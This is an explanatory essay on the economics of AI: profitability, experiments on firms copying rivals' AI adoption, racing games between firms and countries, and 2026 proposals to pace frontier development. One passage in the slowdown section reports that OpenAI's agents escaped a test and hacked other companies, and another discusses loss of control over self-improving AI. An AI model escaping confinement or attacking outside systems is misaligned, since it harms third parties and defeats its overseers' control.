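Cloud companies are profitable too, but they are reinvesting most of the money. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $46 billion in 2025, much of it from ordinary computing. That year, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for buildings and equipment, fell from $38 billion to $11 billion. Profit and free cash flow differ because a company that spends $10 billion on equipment with a ten-year life loses $10 billion of cash immediately but deducts only about $1 billion a year from its profit.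 By late October 2026, building costs had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. If demand for AI falls short, the profits cloud companies report today will turn out to have been too high.

AI developers have large revenues but have needed outside money to pay their costs. OpenAI spent about $8 billion more in 2025 than the roughly $13 billion it took in. Revenue has grown very quickly since. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026.

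A developer can lose money even if every model it sells is profitable. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model that earns $2 billion the next year, after the cost of running it. If it also spends $4 billion that year training a successor, it reports a $2 billion loss. It can keep the profit only if it stops spending more on each new model, which is hard while open-weight rivals are three months behind.

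Most firms that use AI have yet to profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before. That figure counts a company with a tiny gain the same as one with a huge gain. Some of the other 63% may also have saved money with AI but passed the savings on to customers, like the accounting firms in the earlier example.

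Workers' pay had risen little from chatbots by 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as software development and teaching. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but the researchers ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1% in either direction. They estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay. They compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, which gives some evidence of cause, but the study covers only the first two years, and wages take time to change.

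Consumers may have gained more from AI than all the companies that sell it to them. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across about 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for the companies selling it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer estimate of $172 billion a year.

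In 2024, the sellers' revenue was about 7% of the combined total. That is close to the share of the gain that Nordhaus estimated innovators kept at first, but the two figures aren't comparable because Nordhaus measured profit, and many of these sellers made none. The $97 billion also reflects what people say AI is worth to them individually. A job applicant might pay $98 a month for help with writing applications, but if every applicant has the same help, employers still have the same number of jobs to fill.

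## Whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do

Suppose 20 of the 30 hotels in a city start using AI to set their room rates in the same year. They may have bought the software because competitors were taking their guests. Or its price may have fallen from $50,000 to $10,000, giving every hotel that expected to gain $20,000 from it a good reason to buy regardless of what the others did. Either explanation would account for the 20 purchases. Harvard D3, a research institute, gives tax breaks and labour shortages as other reasons two firms might adopt AI at the same time without copying each other.

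The order in which hotels buy the software doesn't show whether they buy it because their rivals did, either. If large hotels gain more from it than small ones, they will buy it first as the price falls, and the small ones will appear to follow them.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what some firms know about their rivals while keeping everything else the same. Two recent experiments did this with thousands of European firms.

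### The experiment in Italy

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment within the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms each estimated what share of similarly sized firms in their industry used AI or robots. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Because the selection was random, any clear difference between the two halves' plans should come from the information.

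Firms underestimated their competitors' AI use by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93% of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low. Cullen and her co-authors suggest that beliefs go out of date quickly when a technology is spreading fast, and that some firms hide their use of it to protect an advantage.

| Outcome | Average without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
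| Share of competitors the firm expects to use AI or robots by 2027 | 19.3% | +8.1 points |
| Firms planning to use robots by 2027 | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI by 2027 | 48.1% | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| Firms planning to use generative AI by 2027 | 52.2% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The information therefore led more firms to plan on using robots but had no clear effect on plans for AI. Among the firms that had most underestimated their competitors, plans to use robots rose by 11.2 points, while plans to use either kind of AI barely changed.

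Among firms that got no information, those that expected more competitors to adopt AI were also more likely to plan to adopt it themselves. The experiment didn't confirm that firms adopt AI because their rivals do, although an ordinary survey would have suggested this from the correlation alone. At least part of the correlation may therefore come from circumstances that competitors share.

### The experiment in twelve EU countries

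Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,316 firms in a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. This time the information covered only AI. Half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. All the firms then said how much of their total investment they expected to spend on AI over the next 12 months.

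These firms also underestimated their competitors, by 14 points at home and 7 points abroad. The information raised the average planned share of investment going to AI from 8.33% to 10.13%. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000.

### From expectations to plans

These averages combine firms that learned a lot with firms that had guessed correctly and learned nothing. To estimate how strongly a firm responds to what it expects its rivals to do, both teams used two-stage least squares. The first stage measures how much the information changed firms' expectations about rivals. The second stage uses only that change to explain the change in firms' own plans.

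The Italian estimate implies that a firm that expects ten more of every hundred competitors to adopt is about 7 percentage points more likely to plan on using robots. For each point by which a firm had underestimated adoption among its competitors, the information raised the share it expected to adopt by 0.339 points and its probability of planning to use robots by 0.242 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.71, close to the published estimate of 0.704.

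The EU experiment has to separate firms' expectations about other firms at home from their expectations about firms abroad. The table shows the effect of the information for each point by which a firm had underestimated either group.

| Group the firm had underestimated | Change in expected share investing at home | Change in expected share investing abroad | Change in the firm's own planned share |
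|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at home | +0.259 | +0.036 | +0.140 |
| Firms abroad | +0.154 | +0.434 | −0.009 |

Let D be a firm's response to a one-point rise in the share it expects to invest at home, and F its response to a one-point rise abroad. The two rows of the table then give two equations:

0.259 × D + 0.036 × F = 0.140

0.154 × D + 0.434 × F = −0.009

The solution is D = 0.57, which is statistically significant, and F = −0.22, which is not. If a firm comes to expect that 34% rather than 24% of similar domestic firms will invest in AI, it plans to devote an extra 5.7% of its investment to AI.

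This method assumes that the information affects a firm's plans only by changing what the firm expects other firms to do. But a manager who reads that a third of similar firms have invested might conclude that AI is more useful than they thought. The method would still attribute the whole change in the manager's plans to new expectations about rivals, so 0.57 may overstate how much firms respond to rivals' adoption itself.

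An estimate of this kind can imply a chain reaction. If each extra adopter in a hundred firms made the others 0.7 percentage points more likely to adopt, ten new adopters would lead to seven more, then about five more, and eventually to a total of about 33, including the first ten. Neither experiment establishes this for AI, because the Italian figure is for robots and the European one is for how much firms spend. A firm that raises AI from 8% to 10% of its investment doesn't add to the number of adopters. Baumann and colleagues also estimated the effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. Their estimate was similar, at 0.54, but too imprecise to rule out zero.

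The chain would also be weaker outside an experiment, because most firms don't receive accurate figures about their competitors and can't respond to adoption they don't know about.

### Why the two results for AI differ

Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. The Italian firms could report plans for experimental, limited or extensive use of AI, but the analysis counted only whether they planned to use it at all. It would therefore miss a firm that moved from planning limited use to planning extensive use, whereas the EU results would include a firm that raised AI from 5% to 8% of its investment.

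Cullen and colleagues also suggest that AI plans had less room to rise, since about half of the Italian firms already intended to use each kind of AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other half could still have changed their minds.

Imprecision may matter more. The 90% confidence intervals for the Italian results include increases of up to 5.1 points for generative AI and 7.4 points for predictive AI, which is larger than the 6.7-point effect on robots. The two experiments don't clearly contradict each other, because neither found a statistically significant effect on their most similar outcome, whether a firm plans to adopt AI at all.

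Italian firms also saw different information, a single figure for AI and robots combined. A metalworking company with 50 or more employees learned that 59% of similar firms used at least one of them. It could reasonably have taken this as news about robots, which 46% of firms in its industry used in 2025. Most Italian firms using AI at the time were only experimenting with it or making limited use of it, so a competitor's use of AI may have seemed less urgent than a competitor's new robots.

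### Fear of falling behind, or evidence that AI works

A firm might adopt AI after its rivals do because it fears losing customers to them. It might also take their adoption as evidence that the technology is worth buying. A baker won't lose customers to bakeries 500 miles away, but can still learn from them that forecasting software can cut waste.

Both studies call either response strategic complementarity, but only fear of losing customers fits the definition used so far, in which a rival's adoption raises a firm's own gain from adopting. The distant bakeries' adoption changes the baker's estimate of what the software would earn, but not the actual amount.

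Competition doesn't always make a firm more eager to adopt, either. In the earlier example of two firms buying a decision system, its value to a firm fell from $9 million a year to $4 million if the rival also had it. Such a firm would have waited after learning that its rival had bought the system. The increases in planned robot use and AI investment suggest that most firms either see their situation differently or learn enough from their rivals to outweigh this effect.

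Both teams tried to separate fear of rivals from learning by comparing markets. A monopolist has no rivals to fear but can still learn from firms elsewhere, so if fear is the main reason firms adopt AI, they should respond more strongly to other firms' adoption in markets with many competitors. The table shows how much a firm's own plans changed for each one-point rise in the share of domestic competitors it expected to adopt.

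| Market | Italy, plans to use robots | EU, share of investment going to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated (many competitors) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| More concentrated (few competitors) | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The EU figures fit the fear of falling behind and the Italian figures show the opposite, but neither pattern is reliable. The Italian difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the less concentrated EU markets, the information changed firms' expectations too little for the method to work well, and even the usual calculation allows a true response anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.6.

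Other comparisons are just as mixed. Italian firms with small market shares responded more strongly than those with large ones, as we would expect if fear drove the response, but firms with low profit margins responded less strongly than those with high margins. Market concentration is also a crude measure of fear, since two airlines that share a route may watch each other more closely than 200 restaurants do.

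Firms showed no overall response to foreign firms' investment in AI. This fits both explanations, because foreign firms are usually more distant competitors and also work under different conditions. But exporters do compete abroad, so if fear drives adoption, they should respond to foreign investment. Among firms with above-median exports, the estimated response was −0.18 and not statistically significant. This counts somewhat against fear, though these firms may not have exported to Germany, France or Italy.

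Why firms follow their rivals in adopting AI affects who gains. If firms learn from each other that AI saves money, news of adoption helps them make a good decision sooner. If they buy it only to avoid losing customers, the same news can lead them all to adopt it and end up poorer. Firms can also misread what their rivals do. A firm that counts 30 adopters as 30 pieces of evidence will overestimate the evidence if 25 of them copied the other five.

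### What firms did afterwards

Both experiments measured intentions. A manager who says in a survey that AI will receive 10% of next year's investment doesn't commit the firm to spending it, and the firm may later forget, run short of money or find that the project costs more than expected. Some managers may also have given a higher figure because they thought the researchers wanted one. Cullen and colleagues doubt this happened in Italy, because it would be odd for managers to exaggerate their plans for robots but not for AI.

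*An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025) describes plans to check what the Italian firms actually did, using a follow-up survey about 12 months later and links to administrative records, such as data on each firm's employees. When Baumann (2025) registered *Innovation Across Borders*, the plan for the EU experiment, it was unclear whether the team could survey the firms again or match their answers to company accounts.

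The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from a German experiment, registered in *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) and scheduled for June 2024. Menkhoff gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry (*Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, 2025). The information made firms more optimistic about how much AI could raise productivity. A year later, firms that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI, provided that the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

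This supports learning as the explanation more than fear, because firms changed their behaviour after they changed their beliefs about what AI could do. The condition about authority makes sense, since an accountant who reads a survey question usually can't commit the firm to new software. But the result covers only some of the firms, so it is weaker evidence of how the information affected German firms in general.

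Menkhoff also found that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. This looks like a response to competition, and it passes some of the gain to customers. Firms that didn't yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business after the same news, whereas they would more likely have become pessimistic if they had mainly been afraid of falling behind.

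### How widely and deeply firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary greatly. Baumann and colleagues cite research based on a US Census Bureau survey, which found that about 18% of American firms used AI, or 23% when larger employers count for more. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports newer Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI. In the EU experiment, 70% of firms said they used it.

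Much of the difference between estimates of AI use comes from which firms are surveyed and how use is defined. The Bank of Italy's survey, which covers firms with at least 20 employees, found that about 28% of firms used AI in 2025. The EU's official survey, which includes firms with as few as ten employees, put the Italian share at 8.2%.

AI use also varies widely between industries. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Fortune. In Italy, the share of firms using it in 2025 ranged from 13% in textiles, clothing and footwear to 48% in property and other services. Engels and Scheufen, in *Artificial intelligence as a competitive factor for the German economy*, found that fewer than 25% of German firms in industries such as construction, wholesale and logistics used it.

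Most AI use is light. Of the firms in the EU experiment, 32% used AI very infrequently, 29% moderately and only 9% significantly. Engels and Scheufen find that German firms mostly use free tools and rarely use AI across the whole company. Schlenker (2025) reports that in a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently.

### Where a purely competitive explanation fails

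Firms plan to adopt AI much more often than they expect their rivals to, so matching rivals is not the main reason they adopt it. Among the EU firms that got no information, the average firm expected about 24% of similar domestic firms to invest in AI over the next year, but roughly three-quarters planned to invest in it themselves. In Italy, the average firm expected only 19% of its competitors to use AI or robots by 2027, while 52% of firms planned to use generative AI. Managers may have had more serious use in mind when they judged their competitors than when they described their own plans, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

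Firms that felt strong pressure to match their rivals would probably also keep track of what those rivals were doing, but most of these firms badly underestimated it. When asked why they used AI, EU firms most often chose improving their core processes (28%) or other processes (25%), followed by supporting research (14%) and lowering labour costs (12%). These answers show that firms had other uses for AI in mind, but they can't rule out keeping up with competitors as a motive, because it wasn't on the list of options.

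Better AI models, available to every firm, explain the timing of adoption more easily than rivalry does. The share of Italian firms using AI rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2024, then by 14 points in a single year. By then, any firm could buy much better models than a few years earlier. That was reason enough to adopt AI without pressure from rivals, though such pressure may have added to the increase.

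Many firms see no use for AI, which also counts against the idea that firms adopt it because their rivals do. *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) reports that roughly a third of Italian firms called AI irrelevant to their business. Among EU firms that made little or no use of AI, the two most common barriers were not seeing it as useful and lacking the skills. These firms may be mistaken, but they don't seem to be losing much so far. An ECB study found no overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and firms that didn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

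Some firms may be wise to wait. McElheran (2026) estimates that AI reduced short-run productivity by roughly 44% at American businesses that were close to not adopting it. McElheran doesn't consider so large a loss typical of digitally advanced firms, which were better prepared. But a firm that rushed to match a better-prepared competitor could lose more by adopting AI badly than by adopting it late.

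Competition could still matter in a way that neither experiment tested. Both measured how firms respond when they learn that rivals have already adopted AI, but a firm may also invest to get ahead of rivals that it thinks haven't adopted it yet. That could be one reason so many firms planned to invest while expecting few of their competitors to do the same.

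## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Firms that invest in AI to get ahead of one another might all be better off if none of them did. The same could be true of traders who pay for speed and countries that compete to build the most capable AI. Whether they can stop depends partly on what each would do if it knew the others had stopped.

### Two kinds of game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with two countries deciding whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Country A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

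| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise. The trading firms in the earlier example were in this position when they both bought faster equipment.

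A stag hunt has different payoffs. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to hold back if it is sure that B will, and races only if it expects B to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of these numbers to matter. But if we take them literally, A should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3, that chance would have to be more than two in three.

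A penalty for racing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the first table, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, which is less than the 3 each side gets if both hold back. If the penalty is more than 2, holding back is best whatever the other side does. Someone must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

Meeting repeatedly can have a similar effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews theory showing that rivals can keep holding back if they are patient enough and likely to detect cheating. If two countries play the first game every year, and each will race forever once it sees the other race, a country that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. It therefore holds back if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the country must value next year at least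 71% as much to hold back. The threat of racing forever doesn't deter a country that can win the contest for good by cheating once.

### Changing the rules of an exchange

A stock exchange can end a race without asking traders to trust one another, because the exchange's own rules make speed valuable. Frequent batch auctions, which Budish and his co-authors proposed, would replace continuous trading with a series of very short auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how they work:

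1. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second.
2. It then treats all of them as if they had arrived together.
3. It sets a single price that balances buying and selling, and every trade takes place at that price.
4. If there aren't enough shares for everyone willing to pay the price, it divides them in proportion to the size of the orders.

In the earlier example, a market maker was offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when news made them worth £10.05, and the fastest buyer made £40. In a batch auction, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the offer. If it were a tenth of a millisecond slower than its rivals, the delay would matter only when the news came in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, or one time in 1,000.

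Even if the market maker were too late, the other firms would have to bid against each other. A firm offering £10.02 would lose to one offering £10.03, and so on until the price was close to £10.05. The market maker would then sell its shares for about what they were worth, and nobody would earn much by being fast. Because the market maker would expect to lose less to faster traders, it could also offer everyone better prices.

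*AHEAD* (2020) cites an estimate that auctions must last at least about 100 milliseconds to remove the profit from speed. Shorter auctions leave some of that profit, but prices go out of date if auctions last too long.

*Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) describes work by Jusselin and others, who used data from the European exchange Euronext to calculate the best interval and concluded that auctions often do better than continuous trading. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) reports that auctions bring the prices of most assets closer to their efficient level, but that continuous trading does better for some assets and lets people trade immediately.

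*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. Cboe Europe and Germany's Xetra hold periodic auctions, but these run alongside continuous trading, where firms can still race.

The American exchange IEX instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Two orders that arrive five microseconds apart stay five microseconds apart, so the same firm still wins. The delay works by giving IEX time to update orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market. It does much less for a market maker who has to send a cancellation, because the cancellation is delayed too.

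These partial measures can't show what would happen if a major exchange gave up continuous trading altogether. An exchange that did so alone might lose traders who want to deal immediately, along with the income it earns from selling fast connections. The batch auction proposal doesn't require traders to agree to hold back, but exchanges would have to give up something, or a regulator would have to make them. In 2016, Budish urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to consider batch auctions.

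### Taxing automation

No exchange sets rules for firms that replace workers with AI. In the layoff model described earlier, five firms each automate 63% of their jobs, and each one's gain from AI is 2.2% of a worker's wage per job. If they all agreed to stop at 35%, each would gain 6.1%. But if one firm broke the agreement and automated 63%, it would gain 10%, while the others' gain would fall to 4.2%.

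An agreement among only some of the firms has the same weakness. If four of the five chose the level of automation that was best for them as a group, they would each automate 42% of their jobs and gain 0.044. The fifth would still automate 63% and gain 0.081, so every firm would rather be outside the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm can't easily see how much its rivals have automated. By the time it finds out, a rival may already have dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations.

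One proposal is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales other firms lose because of it. In the example, each automated job costs the industry 0.35 in sales, of which the automating firm bears 0.07, so the tax is 0.28. The tax reduces the firm's saving on wages, net of its own lost sales, from 0.63 to 0.35. The firm therefore stops automating at 35%, whatever it expects its rivals to do.

A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job, doesn't change this calculation. It raises every firm's sales, but automating one more job still saves the firm as much as before. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the choice that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax. Sharing profits with workers helps slightly. If each firm gave its workers a fifth of its profits, it would automate 62.4% of its jobs instead of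 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see a use for basic income, since it would support people who lost their jobs.

Firms might oppose the automation tax even though it would stop a race that hurts them. At 35% automation, the tax would cost 0.098 per original job, while holding back would add only 0.039 to a firm's profit. Firms would be better off only if they got most of the tax back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the money on the workers who lost their jobs. Those workers would spend half of it on the industry's products, but firms would still gain only about 0.01, compared with 0.02 without the tax.

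The right tax is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how much of their lost wages workers recover. If the government assumed 30% when the true figure was 80%, it would set a tax of 0.28. Without the tax, firms would automate 68% of jobs, 8 percentage points above the 60% that would be best for them as a group. With it, they would automate 40%, which is 20 points too low. That larger error would cost them about six times as much, so the tax would do more harm than the race. A smaller tax would be safer. The calculation also leaves out what customers gain from lower prices, which is a reason to tax less than the model recommends.

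Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move it abroad. A company that answers customers' questions with AI would pay 0.58 per job at home, including the tax, but 0.30 in a country without the tax. They suggest that countries coordinate, or charge for automation at the border, as some have proposed for carbon emissions. A border charge would be hard to apply to services, which don't pass through a port. Each country would also still be tempted to go without the tax to attract firms from countries that have it.

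### The case for racing to AGI

Countries have no government above them to impose a tax or a penalty. The main argument for racing is that AGI could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world with no rival able to resist. Large numbers of AGI systems might speed up research and production so much that their owner's economic lead would become a military one.

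Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this argument: that developers can build AGI soon, that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that holds back risks being at a rival's mercy.

Some people also argue for racing on safety grounds. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the United States should build a large lead over China so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. It could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. The argument has some merit, because a developer with a one-week lead can't test for three months without falling behind.

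Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, without attacking first. China would then have to accept American safety rules, or the United States would have to overpower it without unbearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

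### Why a small lead may not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would bring the expected prize. If we rank AI systems by ability, a country with a level 30 system might dominate one with a level 15 system, but a country with a level 16 system might not. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, which take time to manufacture.

The leads measured so far are short. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on public tests. A leader would have to turn its advantage into overwhelming power within a few months or lengthen its lead.

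A country that is behind might also try to steal the leader's model, since AI companies' defences against theft are generally thought to be at about level two or three out of five, where level five can stop the best-resourced governments. If theft failed, it might sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. It would have more reason to attack if the lead looked more decisive.

The main objection is that AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk lowers the value of winning, but it won't persuade a government to hold back if it trusts its own engineers to keep control. Such a government would also have to consider that its rival might succeed.

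They use these arguments to turn the first table into the second. The danger of both countries racing lowers the payoff for that outcome from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5.

The last of these changes matters most. If holding back together is worth 5, the game is a stag hunt even if racing alone is still worth 4. But a government that valued world domination at 6 would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about how governments value these outcomes, which nobody has measured.

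In the stag hunt, racing is still the better choice against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do in that case, because two reckless programmes might be worse for it than losing to one. They consider such certainty unrealistic and point out that starting to race makes a rival more likely to race.

### Whether there is already a race

Rendall and two colleagues warn of three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. Two of these three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this article develops the same argument and is not independent support for it.

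They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, but it weakens the claim that the United States has no choice but to race.

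The two countries could cooperate on safety even if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants the other to lose control of its AI, so each gains by sharing methods that prevent this, whether or not it gets anything in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some AI safety methods might also make models more useful, and a country would be less willing to share those.

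An agreement to limit AI itself would need more trust, or a way to check that both sides were complying. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. But as methods improve, developers may need less computing power to reach the same ability, so inspectors would have to find more sites, and smaller ones.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. This might buy time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if better defences made sabotage impossible, only missile strikes would be left. A country might then launch one because it wrongly suspected a data centre of hiding a forbidden project.

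Dasdan compares AI with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that countries have limited, and judges that AI is harder to control on most of eight dimensions. These judgements are qualitative and don't show that an agreement is impossible.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI developers discussed slowing down more openly in 2026, after some of their systems got out of control. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

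A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that both companies had endorsed the letter.

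Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. This is easier to support than a slowdown, because developers give up nothing in the meantime. It would still be useful, since developers that couldn't check on each other would have little reason to trust a later agreement.

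At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for a law on frontier AI, including a wait before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and said it would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

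We would expect a gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 if a company feared falling behind by slowing down alone. With a 75-day wait, a developer would always do its research with a model at least 75 days older than its newest. If a measure of ability doubled every year, the older model would be 13% weaker, and if it doubled every three months, 43% weaker. With a 14-day wait, the model would be only 3% weaker in the slower case and 10% weaker in the faster one.

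An American law would not apply to developers in China. With a 90-day wait, American developers might do their research with models about as good as the Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download in December. They could still sell their newest models and would probably have more computing power, so they would keep some of their advantage. But the comparison explains why the employees asked for an international effort.

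### Objections to the proposals

Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December). The concern is reasonable because a large developer can afford tests and paperwork that might ruin a smaller competitor.

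But the proposal is weak evidence of Amodei's motives. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a law that bound its competitors. A better test is whether the details protect large companies, for example by imposing the same costs on a small developer as on Anthropic.

Developers that agree to slow down without a law requiring it may violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce because such agreements tend to raise prices. A court could see an agreement to delay better models in much the same way, even if its purpose was safety.

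On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). An agreement may be hard to prove, since several people can call for the same policy without agreeing to carry it out. But the threat of a lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing how long each would wait.

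Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would avoid much of the problem, because companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with one another.

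### What is binding so far

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is still only a proposal. Anthropic can change its own 14-day rule, and the employees' letter commits nobody to slowing down.

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would limit the share of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier research. For a set period after finishing a model, the developer could test it and sell access to it but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. These rules would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one very large model.

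The spending threshold partly addresses the worry about small competitors. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so their account is not neutral. If the bill passed, developers might try to move research out of California, much as firms might move automation abroad to avoid a tax.

The United States and China have made no binding commitment to slow down. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither statement sets a limit that an inspector could check. Human control could mean that a person approves each decision or only that someone can switch the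 system off.

Such statements would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could help in a stag hunt by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. They would help more if both governments described their agreement in the same way. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither country included this agreement in its written statements after the talks.
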